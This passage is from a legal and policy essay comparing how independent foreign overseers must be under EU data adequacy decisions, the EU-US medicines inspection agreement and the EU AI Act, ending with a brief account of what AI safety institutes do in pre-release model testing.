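Greenstein instead argued that "we don't see any sort of practical impact from that decision", because the FTC and its members remain able and obliged to enforce the law. He pointed to settlements that still bind companies and to the commitment letters sent to the Commission. He is right about the FTC's powers, which the Supreme Court did not change, but the objection is about how the FTC will choose to use them. Austria's similar defence of its regulator failed in 2012.

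His point that few disputes reach the FTC is stronger, since fewer decisions mean fewer occasions for interference. But companies may settle complaints early partly because the FTC could otherwise act, and the most important decision, whether to open an investigation, leaves little record. A steady number of cases would be weak evidence that nothing had changed, because it would not show which companies the FTC had left alone.

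The precondition view seems right in substance, though the form of independence can vary between countries. A foreign country need not copy the GDPR's rules on dismissal, and the European Commission could reasonably accept the FTC's looser grounds in 2023. It is hard to see how it can accept no limits on dismissal, when the president has already dismissed two members because they did not fit his priorities. The reasons given in recitals 58 to 60 no longer describe American law.

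The European Commission can amend or suspend the decision instead of repealing all of it at once. Article 45(6) of the GDPR requires it to consult the US government about a remedy, and it could look for a new safeguard first. It cannot easily defend leaving the decision unchanged on the ground that the FTC's powers are the same.

### Repair by executive order

Noll proposes that the president restore the FTC's independence, or at least that of the part responsible for European data, through an executive order modeled on Biden's 2022 order on surveillance. The order could limit dismissals and forbid interference. Noll thinks it could bind the executive until a president publicly repealed it, though the Attorney General might also have to take part.

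noyb rejects this kind of solution in principle. If the Constitution does not allow Congress to create an independent executive body, Schrems argues, a president cannot create one by internal order. This seems mistaken. The majority objected to Congress taking control away from the president. A president who promises not to use his power, and can withdraw the promise, still has it. Noll makes the same point when he writes that rules the executive imposes on itself do not raise the constitutional problem that the Court decided in *Slaughter*.

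Schrems's other objection, that any president can cancel such an order, is much stronger. This is also the main weakness of the Review Court. Noll himself calls the footing "precarious". He reports that the dismissed Democratic members of the Oversight Board say their removal violated Biden's order, which was meant to bind the president. A court of appeals had put their case on hold until the justices decided *Slaughter*. If the members lose, it will be difficult to argue that a similar order would protect an FTC commissioner.

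An order that covered only the FTC staff who handle European data would leave a further gap, because the FTC's powers belong by statute to its commissioners. The commissioners would still decide whether to sue, and the president could still dismiss them. Independent staff would therefore have to persuade commissioners who were not independent, the reverse of the Austrian case, in which only the staff lacked independence.

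The proposal also depends on Latombe's appeal, which argues that the executive cannot provide an adequate legal basis for the Review Court. If he wins on that point, the FTC's restored independence would probably lose its legal support in Europe too.

Since the ruling, Congress can no longer pass a statute protecting members of an agency like the FTC from at-will dismissal. The main option left is a promise by the president, which is easier to undo but may still have some value. An executive order would make interference visible if it required written reasons for any dismissal and several months' public notice before repeal. The European Commission could provide in advance that its adequacy decision lapses if either condition is broken, so that the president could not quietly break the promise and keep the benefit.

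The US government would first have to want a remedy, and it has little reason to offer one as long as the European Commission says that the framework is sound. Greenstein sees no practical problem to solve, and Noll doubts that there is enough good faith on either side at present.

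## Data regulators in Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Brazil

The Court of Justice has struck down adequacy decisions only for the United States. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) lists 15 other countries and territories that had such a decision in September 2026, including Switzerland and Uruguay. For all of them, the European Commission's judgment of the foreign regulator still stands. These decisions show how strictly the Commission applies the independence test when no court compels it to be strict.

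### The checklist

The usual reference is the Article 29 Working Party's *Adequacy Referential* (2017), known as WP 254. The Working Party consisted of the EU's data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018 and has endorsed the document, which guides the European Commission but does not bind it.

WP 254 is firmer about independence than the GDPR. Article 45(2) of the GDPR requires the Commission to take account of an independent regulator, whereas under WP 254 a foreign system "must" have one. The regulator must act with complete independence and may neither seek nor accept instructions. It must have all the powers necessary to secure compliance and be able to open investigations on its own initiative. WP 254 is softer on staff and budget, to which "consideration should also be given".

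WP 254 does not mention who appoints a regulator's members, how long they serve or who can dismiss them, although the Court had ruled against Hungary over an early dismissal three years before. It tells the Commission to verify that a country's rules work in practice, but gives no method for checking whether a regulator is independent in practice.

The Commission examines appointment, term and dismissal in its decisions. The table compares the four regulators at the time of recognition, except that the Brazilian column also reflects a March 2026 decree. The British column shows the regulator before the 2025 reform.

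| Feature | Japan | South Korea | United Kingdom | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised | January 2019 | December 2021 | June 2021, renewed December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Place in government | Under the Prime Minister | Under the Prime Minister | Separate office | Attached to the Ministry of Justice |
| Appointment | Prime Minister, with the consent of both houses of parliament | President, partly on nominations from political parties | The monarch, on the government's recommendation | President, after Senate approval |
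| Term | Five years, renewable | Three years, renewable once | Up to seven years, not renewable | Five years (four for directors already in office) |
| Dismissal | Listed grounds only | Listed grounds only | Listed grounds, after a vote in both houses of Parliament | Final criminal conviction or disciplinary penalty |
| Main source of money | State budget | State budget | Fees from organisations that handle personal data | Federal budget |
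| Power to fine | None of its own | Up to 3% of turnover for some violations | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Up to 2% of revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million (€7.8 million) |

All four countries have laws that limit when members of their data regulators can be dismissed, a protection that members of the US Federal Trade Commission have lost. The European Commission has been more flexible about other aspects of independence. For example, South Korea's three-year term is shorter than the four-year minimum that the GDPR sets for EU countries, and the Japanese and South Korean regulators both sit under a prime minister.

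### Japan

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission began work in 2016, three years before the EU recognised it. Its nine members exercise their powers independently under the data protection law, which also bars them from political activity.

In 2019 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission could inspect companies, make recommendations and issue binding orders, but it could not fine anyone. Disobeying an order was a criminal offence, with a maximum fine of ¥300,000 (about €2,400) and a maximum prison term of six months. The European Commission accepted this arrangement even though authorities in the EU can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

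A regulator that cannot issue fines can still be independent. But if it relies on prosecutors to punish disobedience, it depends on another part of the state at the point where a powerful company is most likely to resist. An assessor would want to know whether prosecutors had ever refused such a case, though a young regulator has little history to examine.

The member states approved the decision by consensus, without a formal vote, according to *Shrouded in Secrecy*, Czerniawski's 2024 study of the committee that votes on adequacy.

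### South Korea

South Korea is the clearest case of a regulator's weakness delaying recognition. Its Personal Information Protection Commission used to have a mainly advisory and deliberative role, while the interior ministry and the telecoms regulator held most of the data protection enforcement powers. According to the Korean government, adequacy talks stopped twice because the country had no sufficiently independent supervisor.

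South Korea passed a reform on 9 January 2020 that gave supervision of data protection to its Personal Information Protection Commission. The reform took effect that August. South Korea and the EU concluded their adequacy talks in March 2021, and the EU adopted its adequacy decision in December.

In the essay *Should the EU’s adequacy criteria for international data transfers be changed?*, law student Ombiro examines how the European Commission assessed the regulator. The Commission checked its composition, appointments, tenure, conflicts of interest, dismissal, budget and powers, in each case relying mainly on the statute. Ombiro objects that the new authority had little time to show how it would behave. It had worked in its new form for only seven months when the talks ended and about 16 months when the EU adopted the decision.

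She also argues that a regulator under the Prime Minister is at risk of "anticipatory obedience", which the Court of Justice calls prior compliance. Korean law partly addresses this risk. The Prime Minister can generally direct government agencies and cancel their decisions, but the data protection statute excludes that power when the regulator investigates violations or handles complaints. On paper, South Korea would therefore pass the test Germany failed in 2010. The Austrian test is harder to pass because it depends on who promotes the regulator's staff and what the Prime Minister's office can find out about open cases. Ombiro's account does not suggest that the European Commission looked into this.

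### The United Kingdom

When the EU recognised the United Kingdom in June 2021, the UK regulator was a single official, the Information Commissioner. The Commissioner could serve only one term and so had no hope of reappointment, the incentive Hungary had pointed out to the Court of Justice. Unusually, the EU's decision would lapse after four years unless the European Commission renewed it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the Commissioner with an Information Commission run by a board. The monarch still appoints the chair on the government's recommendation, and can remove the chair only if both houses of Parliament vote for it. But a minister appoints the other non-executive members and can remove them on listed grounds without a parliamentary vote. Most of the people who run the regulator are therefore less protected than the Commissioner was. The new structure is not clearly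 below the EU standard, because the GDPR also lets governments appoint regulators and does not require a parliamentary vote to dismiss them.

The Act also lets ministers change more of the data protection rules by regulation, which Parliament scrutinises less closely than a statute. An earlier bill, which fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, would also have allowed ministers to set strategic priorities for the regulator, but the 2025 Act does not.

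The Board gave its opinion on renewal in October 2025. It welcomed the continuing similarity between British and EU law, but asked the Commission to look further into ministers' new powers and the regulator's new structure. It also noted that Britain's test for approving data transfers to other countries no longer requires their data protection authorities to be independent. Under the 2025 Act, the minister considers whether a country has such an authority and what powers it has.

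Data can move freely from France to Britain under the EU's adequacy decision, and then from Britain to a country that Britain has approved under its own looser test. Recognising a country therefore means relying to some extent on that country's own approvals. The European Commission nevertheless renewed its decision on Britain for six years in December 2025.

### Brazil

The newest decision, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (European Commission, 2026), shows most fully how the Commission works. Its section on supervision starts with the WP 254 standard that a regulator should act with complete independence and impartiality, then applies it to Brazil's regulator, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD).

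A 2022 law gave the ANPD technical and decision-making autonomy and repealed provisions that had made its work and finances depend on the government's authorisation. In September 2025 the government turned it into a regulatory agency, like those for electricity and telecoms. The change lengthened directors' terms from four years to five and created a career track with 200 posts. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), under the new arrangement the ANPD would also send its budget directly to the planning ministry instead of through the Ministry of Justice.

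The government made this change by provisional measure, a presidential act that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it in time. The Senado Federal, the upper house of Congress, gave the final deadline as 25 February 2026. The ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado* records that Congress converted the measure into law that day, a month after the EU decision. In its passage on the regulator, the European Commission calls the measure a decree and does not mention that it could lapse. The risk was limited, because the ANPD would have kept its autonomy under the 2022 law. But part of what the Commission described, including the longer terms, still depended on Congress's approval.

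Brazil's conversion of the ANPD into a federal regulator was also incomplete. Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) set out the agency's structure and abolished the old authority three weeks after publication. It grants the agency functional, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy but keeps it attached to the Ministry of Justice. Baumert (2026), in *Elevation of Brazil ANPD to federal regulator brings tougher enforcement tests*, reports that the new status strengthens the agency's independence in making decisions and brings more federal oversight.

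In Brazil's case, the Commission did look at some conduct. No ANPD director had faced dismissal or disciplinary proceedings, and the board stayed the same through the change of government in 2023. This evidence resembles the turnover measure Hanretty and Koop used for European regulators and has the same weakness.

The ANPD's enforcement record is better evidence of its independence. It issued several warnings to the Ministry of Health, including one for failing to report a data breach, which shows that it will act against the government. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train generative AI, with a daily fine of R$50,000 (€7,800) for non-compliance. But its first fines totalled only R$14,400 (about €2,200), and it cannot fine public bodies. It is also small, with 141 staff at the end of 2023 and a budget of about €2.9 million for 2025.

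The Commission calls this "a strong record of enforcement". Kuźnicka-Błaszkowska (2025), in *The meaning of „adequate” under GDPR*, writes that Brazil's system "lacks robust enforcement mechanisms", but she gives no details. The Commission's phrase seems generous for a regulator with such a small budget. But on the narrower question of independence, an assessor can learn more from the warnings to a ministry than from the size of the fines.

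The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) main question was how far the proposals of an advisory council within Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, influence the regulator's work. The council includes representatives of the government, Congress, the courts, business, trade unions and civil society, and it may propose strategic guidelines and recommend actions. The European Commission answered that the council is purely advisory, that its recommendations do not bind the ANPD, and that it has no part in enforcement. This settles the council's legal position but not the question of its influence, since non-binding recommendations can still affect a regulator's work.

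On the day of the EU decision, Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, adopted its own resolution recognising the EU (ANPD, 2026). Recognition is therefore mutual, as it is between the EU and Japan.

### Argentina

The European Commission recognised Argentina in 2003. Ombiro, drawing on the legal scholar Karen McCullagh, writes that the Argentine regulator had not issued substantial guidance, taken enforcement action or imposed a sanction by then. The Commission adopted no recognition decisions for Burkina Faso, Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia. The reasons given included a lack of case law or decisions from which to judge how well their regulators worked.

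If the Commission had treated these countries alike, it would either have made Argentina wait or not have counted the lack of a record against the other four. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the lack of a record was only one reason for not recognising the four, and their laws may have had other faults. Argentina's decision also predates the stricter standard set by Schrems I.

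That defence does not work for South Korea, which the Commission recognised six years after Schrems I. The Korean regulator was active, but it had a very short record as a single independent authority. The Commission seems willing to recognise a regulator on the basis of a new law and use later reviews to check whether the law works. This approach is reasonable if the reviews are thorough. Argentina's first review under the GDPR came in January 2024, more than 20 years after recognition.

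### Recognition as a reason to reform

An adequacy decision is valuable to a country's companies, so its government has a reason to meet the Commission's demands. South Korea is the best evidence that this incentive can change a regulator. Its talks with the Commission stalled over supervision, then succeeded within months of the country reorganising it. Other domestic motives may have contributed, but the order of events and the government's own account both support a link between the talks and the reorganisation.

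Brazil is weaker evidence that the prospect of EU recognition encourages governments to make their regulators independent. The Commission sent its draft decision to the Board on 5 September 2025, twelve days before the president turned the regulator, the ANPD, into an agency, so the Commission was already prepared to recognise Brazil without that step. The ANPD may also have been converted because it needed more staff. On the day of the conversion, Brazil made it responsible for enforcing a new law on the protection of children online. The 2022 law is better evidence because it removed the kind of government control that the Commission would have objected to, but Brazil may also have had its own reasons for passing it.

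The incentive is weaker after recognition because the Commission rarely threatens to withdraw a decision. It has never repealed one on its own initiative, not even Safe Harbour. An expiry date like the British one strengthens the incentive, since the foreign government knows when the Commission must next decide. Britain's wish to keep its adequacy status may be one reason the 2025 Act dropped the power to set the regulator's priorities, although this is hard to prove.

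The Commission does not publish a list of the countries it is negotiating with. Czerniawski argues that publishing one would also increase the pressure, because companies that want free data flows would press their own governments to meet the conditions.

### A softer test than the Court's

Under the essential equivalence standard, some differences between these regulators and European ones are legitimate. For example, a three-year term with protection against dismissal may secure independence about as well as a four-year term.

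The larger difference is in how the Commission and the Court of Justice treat doubt. The Court ruled against Germany and Austria without evidence of actual interference, whereas the Commission tends to find a regulator independent if the statute limits dismissal and forbids instructions, unless something suggests otherwise. Neither the structure of the Korean regulator nor Brazil's advisory council raises a serious problem under the Commission's approach, but under the Austrian ruling both would at least call for a closer look at staff and informal contacts.

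Ombiro offers an explanation unrelated to trade. The EU has had difficulty securing the independence of its own authorities, so the Commission is in a weak position to demand more from others. This is plausible, although the Court has ruled against both member countries and foreign systems.

The success rate of adequacy decisions in court is weak evidence of how well the Commission judges regulators. Czerniawski calculates that the Court has annulled two of the thirteen decisions made under the 1995 directive, or 15%, but this treats every untested decision as sound. Both annulments resulted from one activist's complaint, and nobody has brought a comparable case about Argentina or South Korea.

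### The charge that trade decides

Czerniawski argues that adequacy began as a technical procedure and has become a political tool. Japan received its adequacy decision just before its economic partnership agreement with the EU took effect. The Commission has tried three times to reach an arrangement with the United States while passing over neighbouring countries such as Ukraine. It also controls nearly every stage, because it negotiates with the foreign government, assesses the country's law, drafts the decision and chairs the committee that votes on it. It never publishes the legal studies behind its assessments. Czerniawski concludes that the Commission cannot be an "honest broker" for its own drafts.

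The Commission considers trade when choosing countries for adequacy talks. Its 2017 paper on international data flows lists four factors: the extent of commercial relations, the volume of data flows, whether the country could be a model for its region, and the overall political relationship. In response to criticism, the Commission says these factors determine which countries it talks to, not whether a country is found adequate. The same paper states that EU data protection rules cannot be a subject of trade negotiations and that adequacy talks and trade talks must follow separate tracks.

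South Korea's case supports the Commission's position. The country had a free trade agreement with the EU from 2011, but its recognition talks stalled, and it did not obtain recognition until it had reformed its regulator a decade later. Trade alone was therefore not enough. Politics can also delay a decision. Kuźnicka-Błaszkowska mentions that Ireland held up Israel's recognition over allegations that the Israeli government had been involved in forging Irish passports.

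But choosing a country and judging it are harder to separate than the Commission suggests. Once officials have negotiated for years and announced an agreement in principle, they find it harder to conclude that the regulator falls short. The pressure against such a finding is even stronger when companies already rely on a decision, as the history of Safe Harbour shows. The evidence therefore supports a narrower charge than Czerniawski's. Trade clearly affects which countries the Commission assesses and how soon, and it probably makes the Commission slower to withdraw a decision, but there is little proof that it has led the Commission to approve a regulator it would otherwise have failed.

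The secrecy makes that hard to check. Ombiro wants the Board to add specific, empirical criteria for actual independence to WP 254. Czerniawski wants a separate law on adequacy procedure, with deadlines and reporting duties. Ombiro's proposal would do more to improve the test, but unless the Commission also published the evidence, outsiders could not tell whether it had applied the new criteria properly.

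## Foreign inspectors and testers: medicines inspections and the EU AI Act

Some recognition regimes do not require a foreign overseer to be independent of its own government. When the United States accepts a French inspection report on a tablet factory, it needs to know that the inspectors understand such factories and have no stake in the one they visited, but it does not ask whether France's health minister could dismiss the head of the inspectorate. Agreements on inspection and product testing usually work this way, and the EU's AI Act takes most of its rules on assessors from the same tradition.

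### How a mutual recognition agreement works

A mutual recognition agreement for products normally relies on designating authorities, which are public bodies, often ministries or their agencies, that choose competent laboratories and certifiers on their own territory. A German laboratory can test radios against American rules only after a German designating authority has chosen and proposed it. Once both sides have listed the laboratory, the American regulator must accept its reports. The German authority must keep monitoring the laboratory, and the American side can contest the laboratory's competence, which may lead to its suspension. Each side can still take a dangerous product off its own market.

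The importing country therefore trusts a foreign government to vouch for the laboratory. That is easier to accept when the question is technical and the purpose is commercial. The preamble to the 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the United States and the European Community gives easier trade as the agreement's aim, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also describes such agreements as trade agreements in *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*. Adequacy decisions, by contrast, are meant to protect a fundamental right.

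Medicines inspectors usually work for the state already, so the current EU-US arrangement for medicines drops the designating step. Each side assesses the other's inspectorates directly and decides which to recognise. The arrangement is an annex to the 1998 agreement, and the two sides rewrote that annex in *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

### The EU-US agreement on medicines inspections

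Good manufacturing practice is the set of rules that keeps the quality of medicines consistent, from raw materials to the testing laboratory. The 1998 agreement covered inspections under these rules, but the two sides never fully implemented that part. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) that American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same factory in the same year, even when it had a strong record.

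The second attempt began in September 2014, when the EU invited the FDA to observe its internal audits, in which EU auditors check whether a national inspectorate works properly. FDA staff followed the auditors while the auditors followed national inspectors around a factory. The audits used 78 indicators, most of them from an international scheme to which the FDA and more than 50 other regulators belong.

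The FDA assessed every EU country separately, because each has its own inspectorate and some freedom in how it applies EU law. Each inspectorate had to submit:

- the report of an audit that the FDA had been invited to observe
- a conflict-of-interest questionnaire, written by the FDA and signed by one of the inspectorate's senior officials
- four inspection reports
- its procedures for finishing reports and training inspectors, with the training files of the inspectors who wrote those four reports
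- a list of the factories it supervised

The FDA then had 70 days from receiving the translated papers to decide whether the inspectorate was "capable". The annex lists seven criteria. The inspectorate must have legal authority to inspect, manage conflicts of interest "in an ethical manner", evaluate and mitigate risks, and maintain appropriate oversight of the factories in its territory. It must also have and use sufficient resources, employ qualified inspectors, and have the tools to protect the public from poor-quality medicines.

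None of the seven criteria mentions the government, and the annex does not define "conflict of interest". The FDA reviewed each country's conflict-of-interest policies but did not specify in its published explanation what it looked for. In ordinary use, an inspector has a conflict of interest if they own shares in a manufacturer or hope to work for one. The term could also cover a health ministry that owns a vaccine plant and employs the inspectors, but no criterion requires an assessor to look for that.

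The EU had only one inspectorate to assess, the FDA. It audited the agency along the lines of its internal audits and compared American manufacturing rules with its own. According to *MRA*, a report on the trade website gmp-compliance.org, the British medicines regulator agreed to lead the EU's team in 2015. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA could inspect factories at a level equivalent to its own.

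The FDA took longer. By 1 November 2017, when the two sides began to rely on each other's inspections, it had recognised eight of the 28 inspectorates. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), it recognised Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July 2019. The whole annex would have lapsed if the FDA had received all the documents but missed the 15 July deadline.

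The EU had a commercial reason to insist that the FDA recognise every EU inspectorate for human medicines, because its importers could stop retesting batches of American medicines only after that. The annex gave both sides an incentive to avoid delays in the assessments, and adequacy procedures mostly lack such an incentive.

### Why the FDA could belong to a government department

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary sits in the president's cabinet, and the president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner at will. The Privacy Shield Ombudsperson was similarly placed within the State Department, and in 2020 the Court of Justice found that this undermined her independence. European inspectorates are not much further from their governments. The annex lists a division of Luxembourg's health ministry and the pharmaceutical services of Cyprus's health ministry,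 and the FDA recognised both countries in 2019.

The best explanation is that accepting a report under Article 8 of the annex only commits each side to relying on its factual findings. The importing side still decides what to do about them, so the FDA need not act against a factory just because a European authority has. By contrast, a European whose data goes to the United States depends on American officials to make the decisions and enforce them.

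The importing side can also check for itself. It may reject a report if the report contains material inconsistencies or if tests on the product reveal a defect. It can ask the foreign inspectorate for a new inspection, and the inspectorate has 15 days to answer. If the inspectorate declines, the importing side may inspect the factory itself. So if the importing side knows where the factory is, it can get an inspection even when the foreign inspectorate does not want one.

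The exporting country's own patients often take the same medicines, so its government usually wants honest inspections. This incentive is weaker for factories that produce only for export. During a shortage, a health ministry might also prefer that inspectors leave a troubled factory open, but doing so would harm patients at home as well as abroad, which limits the temptation. A government that shields a data company from a foreigner's complaint does not harm its own people in this way.

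Recognition is also easy to withdraw. Under Article 13 either side can suspend an inspectorate if it gives objective reasons in writing, and it then no longer has to accept that inspectorate's new reports. Earlier reports remain valid unless there is a health or safety reason to reject them. A joint committee discusses the suspension but cannot block it. After recognition the FDA requires an audit of each inspectorate every five to six years and may observe the audit. If six years pass without one, the FDA can carry out its own.

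The agreement is meant to free FDA inspectors from visiting European factories so that they can go where the risk is higher, but it also leaves the FDA with fewer findings of its own to compare with European ones. Gradual political pressure on an inspectorate could therefore go unnoticed between audits. The annex relies more on the threat of losing trust without notice than on constant checking, so it works best where a defective product will eventually reveal a bad inspection report.

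So far neither the EU nor the United States has scaled back the arrangement. Since 1 October 2025 EU authorities have been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States. By then the dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission had already put American data oversight in dispute. On 29 May 2026 the FDA finished assessing the EU's inspectorates for veterinary medicines. Vaccines and medicines made from human plasma remain outside the arrangement.

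### Assessors and authorities in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or that control a safety function in a medical device. A notified body must check some of these systems before sale, mainly products that already need an outside check under other EU laws, and certain biometric systems.

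*Article 31*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, sets strict rules on notified bodies' independence from industry. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the company's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems, or do anything that conflicts with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy.

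Article 31 does not require notified bodies to be independent of the state. A notified body must carry liability insurance unless its government assumes the liability or is "itself directly responsible for the conformity assessment", so the drafters expected some governments to do the assessments themselves.

The European Commission's text of *Article 28* also requires each country to have a notifying authority to select and monitor notified bodies. The authority must avoid conflicts of interest with those bodies. The officials who decide on a body must be different from those who assessed it, and the authority may not sell consultancy services or do the same work as notified bodies. These rules guard against an authority that competes with the bodies it supervises or depends on them.

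*Article 70* of the EU AI Act is the text closest to data protection law. It requires notifying authorities, and the market surveillance authorities that check AI systems after sale, to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The table compares this with the other standards.

| Body | Standard | Does it cover the government? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notified body (AI Act, Article 31) | Independent of the provider, other interested operators and competitors | No |
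| Notifying authority (AI Act, Article 28) | No conflict of interest with the bodies it supervises | No |
| National AI authorities (AI Act, Article 70) | Exercise powers "independently, impartially and without bias" | Not stated |
| Authority for AI in policing, border control and justice (AI Act, Article 74) | Same conditions as a data protection authority | Yes |
| Data protection authority (GDPR, Article 52) | Complete independence | Yes |

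Article 70 omits the word "complete", on which the Court of Justice relied in its 2010 ruling against Germany. It also doesn't ban instructions to the authorities or require a minimum term, protection against dismissal or a separate budget. Countries must give the authorities adequate staff and money and report on this to the European Commission every two years, but a unit inside an economics ministry could meet that requirement.

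A court could still read more into Article 70. A minister's order to drop the case against a particular company would be hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of independence, which the Court of Justice adopted in that ruling. But Article 70 ties independence to the objectivity of the authorities' work and does not address how they are organised. It most likely bars ministers from dictating individual decisions but lets them employ the people who make them. This is roughly the functional independence that Austria offered in 2012, which the Court found insufficient for data protection.

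Article 74 supports this narrower reading. To oversee AI that police forces, border guards and courts use, a country must appoint either its data protection authority or another body that meets the independence conditions of the EU's directive on data protection in policing. EU lawmakers evidently could require independence from government, and did so where the government is the user. They took less account of the favouritism towards important local firms that the Court warned of in 2010, although a country with one promising AI developer has the same motive to favour it.

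### The 2026 amendments

An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The requirements will now apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

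The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the AI Act's independence rules unchanged. It adds two paragraphs to Article 28 that let a body apply once for designation under several laws, and changes a paragraph of Article 70 about guidance for companies. For 18 months, bodies already approved under other EU product laws may also assess AI in those products, provided they have been checked against a shortened list of requirements, which keeps two paragraphs of Article 31 on independence from industry and two on competence.

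The national authorities have little track record to judge. Countries had to appoint them by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The Commission can sue countries that fail to appoint an authority.

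### Foreign assessors under Article 39

The Act also allows foreign bodies to do the work of notified bodies. Under *Article 39*, the EU must have an agreement with the country whose law governs the body, and the body must meet the requirements of Article 31 or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". *Recital 127* encourages the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose and refers to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's treaty on technical barriers to trade.

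A testing company in Seoul would thus have to show that it is independent of AI developers, but not of the South Korean government, because Article 31 does not require European bodies to be independent of their governments either. This is a light test compared with the scrutiny of South Korea's data regulator. It is also incomplete, because Article 39 does not specify who in the foreign country would choose and monitor the testing companies, or what would happen if that authority came under pressure. The agreement would have to settle both questions, and its negotiators could require as much or as little independence as they liked.

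The 2026 amendments did not change Article 39 or name any country that qualifies. An agreement would also have little to cover before December 2027, when companies must start meeting the requirements that a foreign body would test against. Judging by the medicines agreement, that does not leave much time. The FDA needed almost five years to assess inspectorates that had been doing the same job for decades, while most AI assessors have no track record.

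### Would the AI Office pass the EU's own test?

Article 39 covers assessors of high-risk systems. It does not extend to general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office, which also represents the EU among the world's AI safety institutes.

The AI Office is legally a "function" of the European Commission, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission, as the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* shows. The July amendments gave the Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as AI in medical devices, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand documents, enter business premises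 and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

If the Office were a foreign data regulator being assessed for an EU adequacy decision, it would fail the German test because its decisions belong to the Commission, whose members are politicians. It would fail the Austrian test because the Commission also employs and promotes its staff, and the Hungarian test because the Act does not protect the head of the Office against early removal. The responsible commissioner has no such protection either, since the EU treaties require a commissioner to resign if the Commission's president asks.

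One defence is that the treaties require the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbid its members to take instructions from any government. The French government therefore cannot order the AI Office to spare a French developer, though it might find a way to influence an authority in Paris. But the Commission has interests of its own. It negotiates trade agreements with the countries where most large AI developers are based, and the Act it enforces is also meant to promote the use of AI and support innovation. EU law does not treat the Commission as independent enough to police itself. A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data and, under Article 70, their use of AI. It can also fine them, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

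The practical case for the AI Office is stronger. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so 27 national authorities would duplicate each other's work and might reach different conclusions about the same model. Few countries could hire enough specialists. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that enforcement will be uneven even for the parts of the Act that stay with national authorities. The Commission also enforces the EU's rules for very large online platforms, so one institution can deal with a company whose chatbot and search engine raise related problems. No treaty requires AI supervisors to have the kind of independence that the Charter requires for data protection authorities.

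The EU could have created a separate agency instead. The Court of Justice has long limited how much discretion lawmakers may give agencies not mentioned in the treaties, and deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk" requires a good deal of it. This is a reason for caution about an agency, but it does not rule one out. It also does not apply to smaller protections that lawmakers could have adopted, such as giving the head of the Office a fixed term or barring the commissioners responsible for trade from taking part in its cases.

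The amendments contain some safeguards against the Office quietly dropping a case. If a national authority asks the Office to look into an AI system that the Office supervises, the Office must answer within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. It must publish its decisions on violations, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change its fines. But only the authority that asked receives the reasons for not acting. The amendments provide for adequate resources for the Office "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding depends on the yearly negotiation over the EU's budget.

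This limits what the EU can credibly ask of others. It could demand independent data regulators from Japan or Brazil because it had imposed the same standard on its own members. An agreement on AI would be mutual, so a partner told that its AI regulator was too close to the government could reply that the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. The partner could still assess the Office using the medicines annex's questions about legal powers, staff, resources and conflicts of interest, and the Office would be much more likely to pass that test than a test of independence.

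## AI safety institutes and their international network

Governments set up AI safety institutes to test advanced AI models and research their risks. Unlike the EU's AI Office, which can fine a developer that breaks its rules, most of these institutes cannot impose fines. Britain opened one in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with similar bodies.

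If governments start to recognise each other's work on the most capable models, they will probably begin with the institutes' test results, because a foreign official can use a test result without accepting anyone else's decisions. The FDA uses French inspection reports in much the same way.

### What the institutes do

AI safety institutes are best known for testing models before release. A developer gives an institute's staff early access to a model, and they measure whether it could, for example, help someone break into a bank's network or make a chemical weapon. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, because a model's refusals would otherwise hide what it can do. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the US Commerce Department that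 houses the American institute.) Staff also red-team the safeguards, attacking them to see whether they hold. The developer can use the findings to fix problems before release, but it does not have to.

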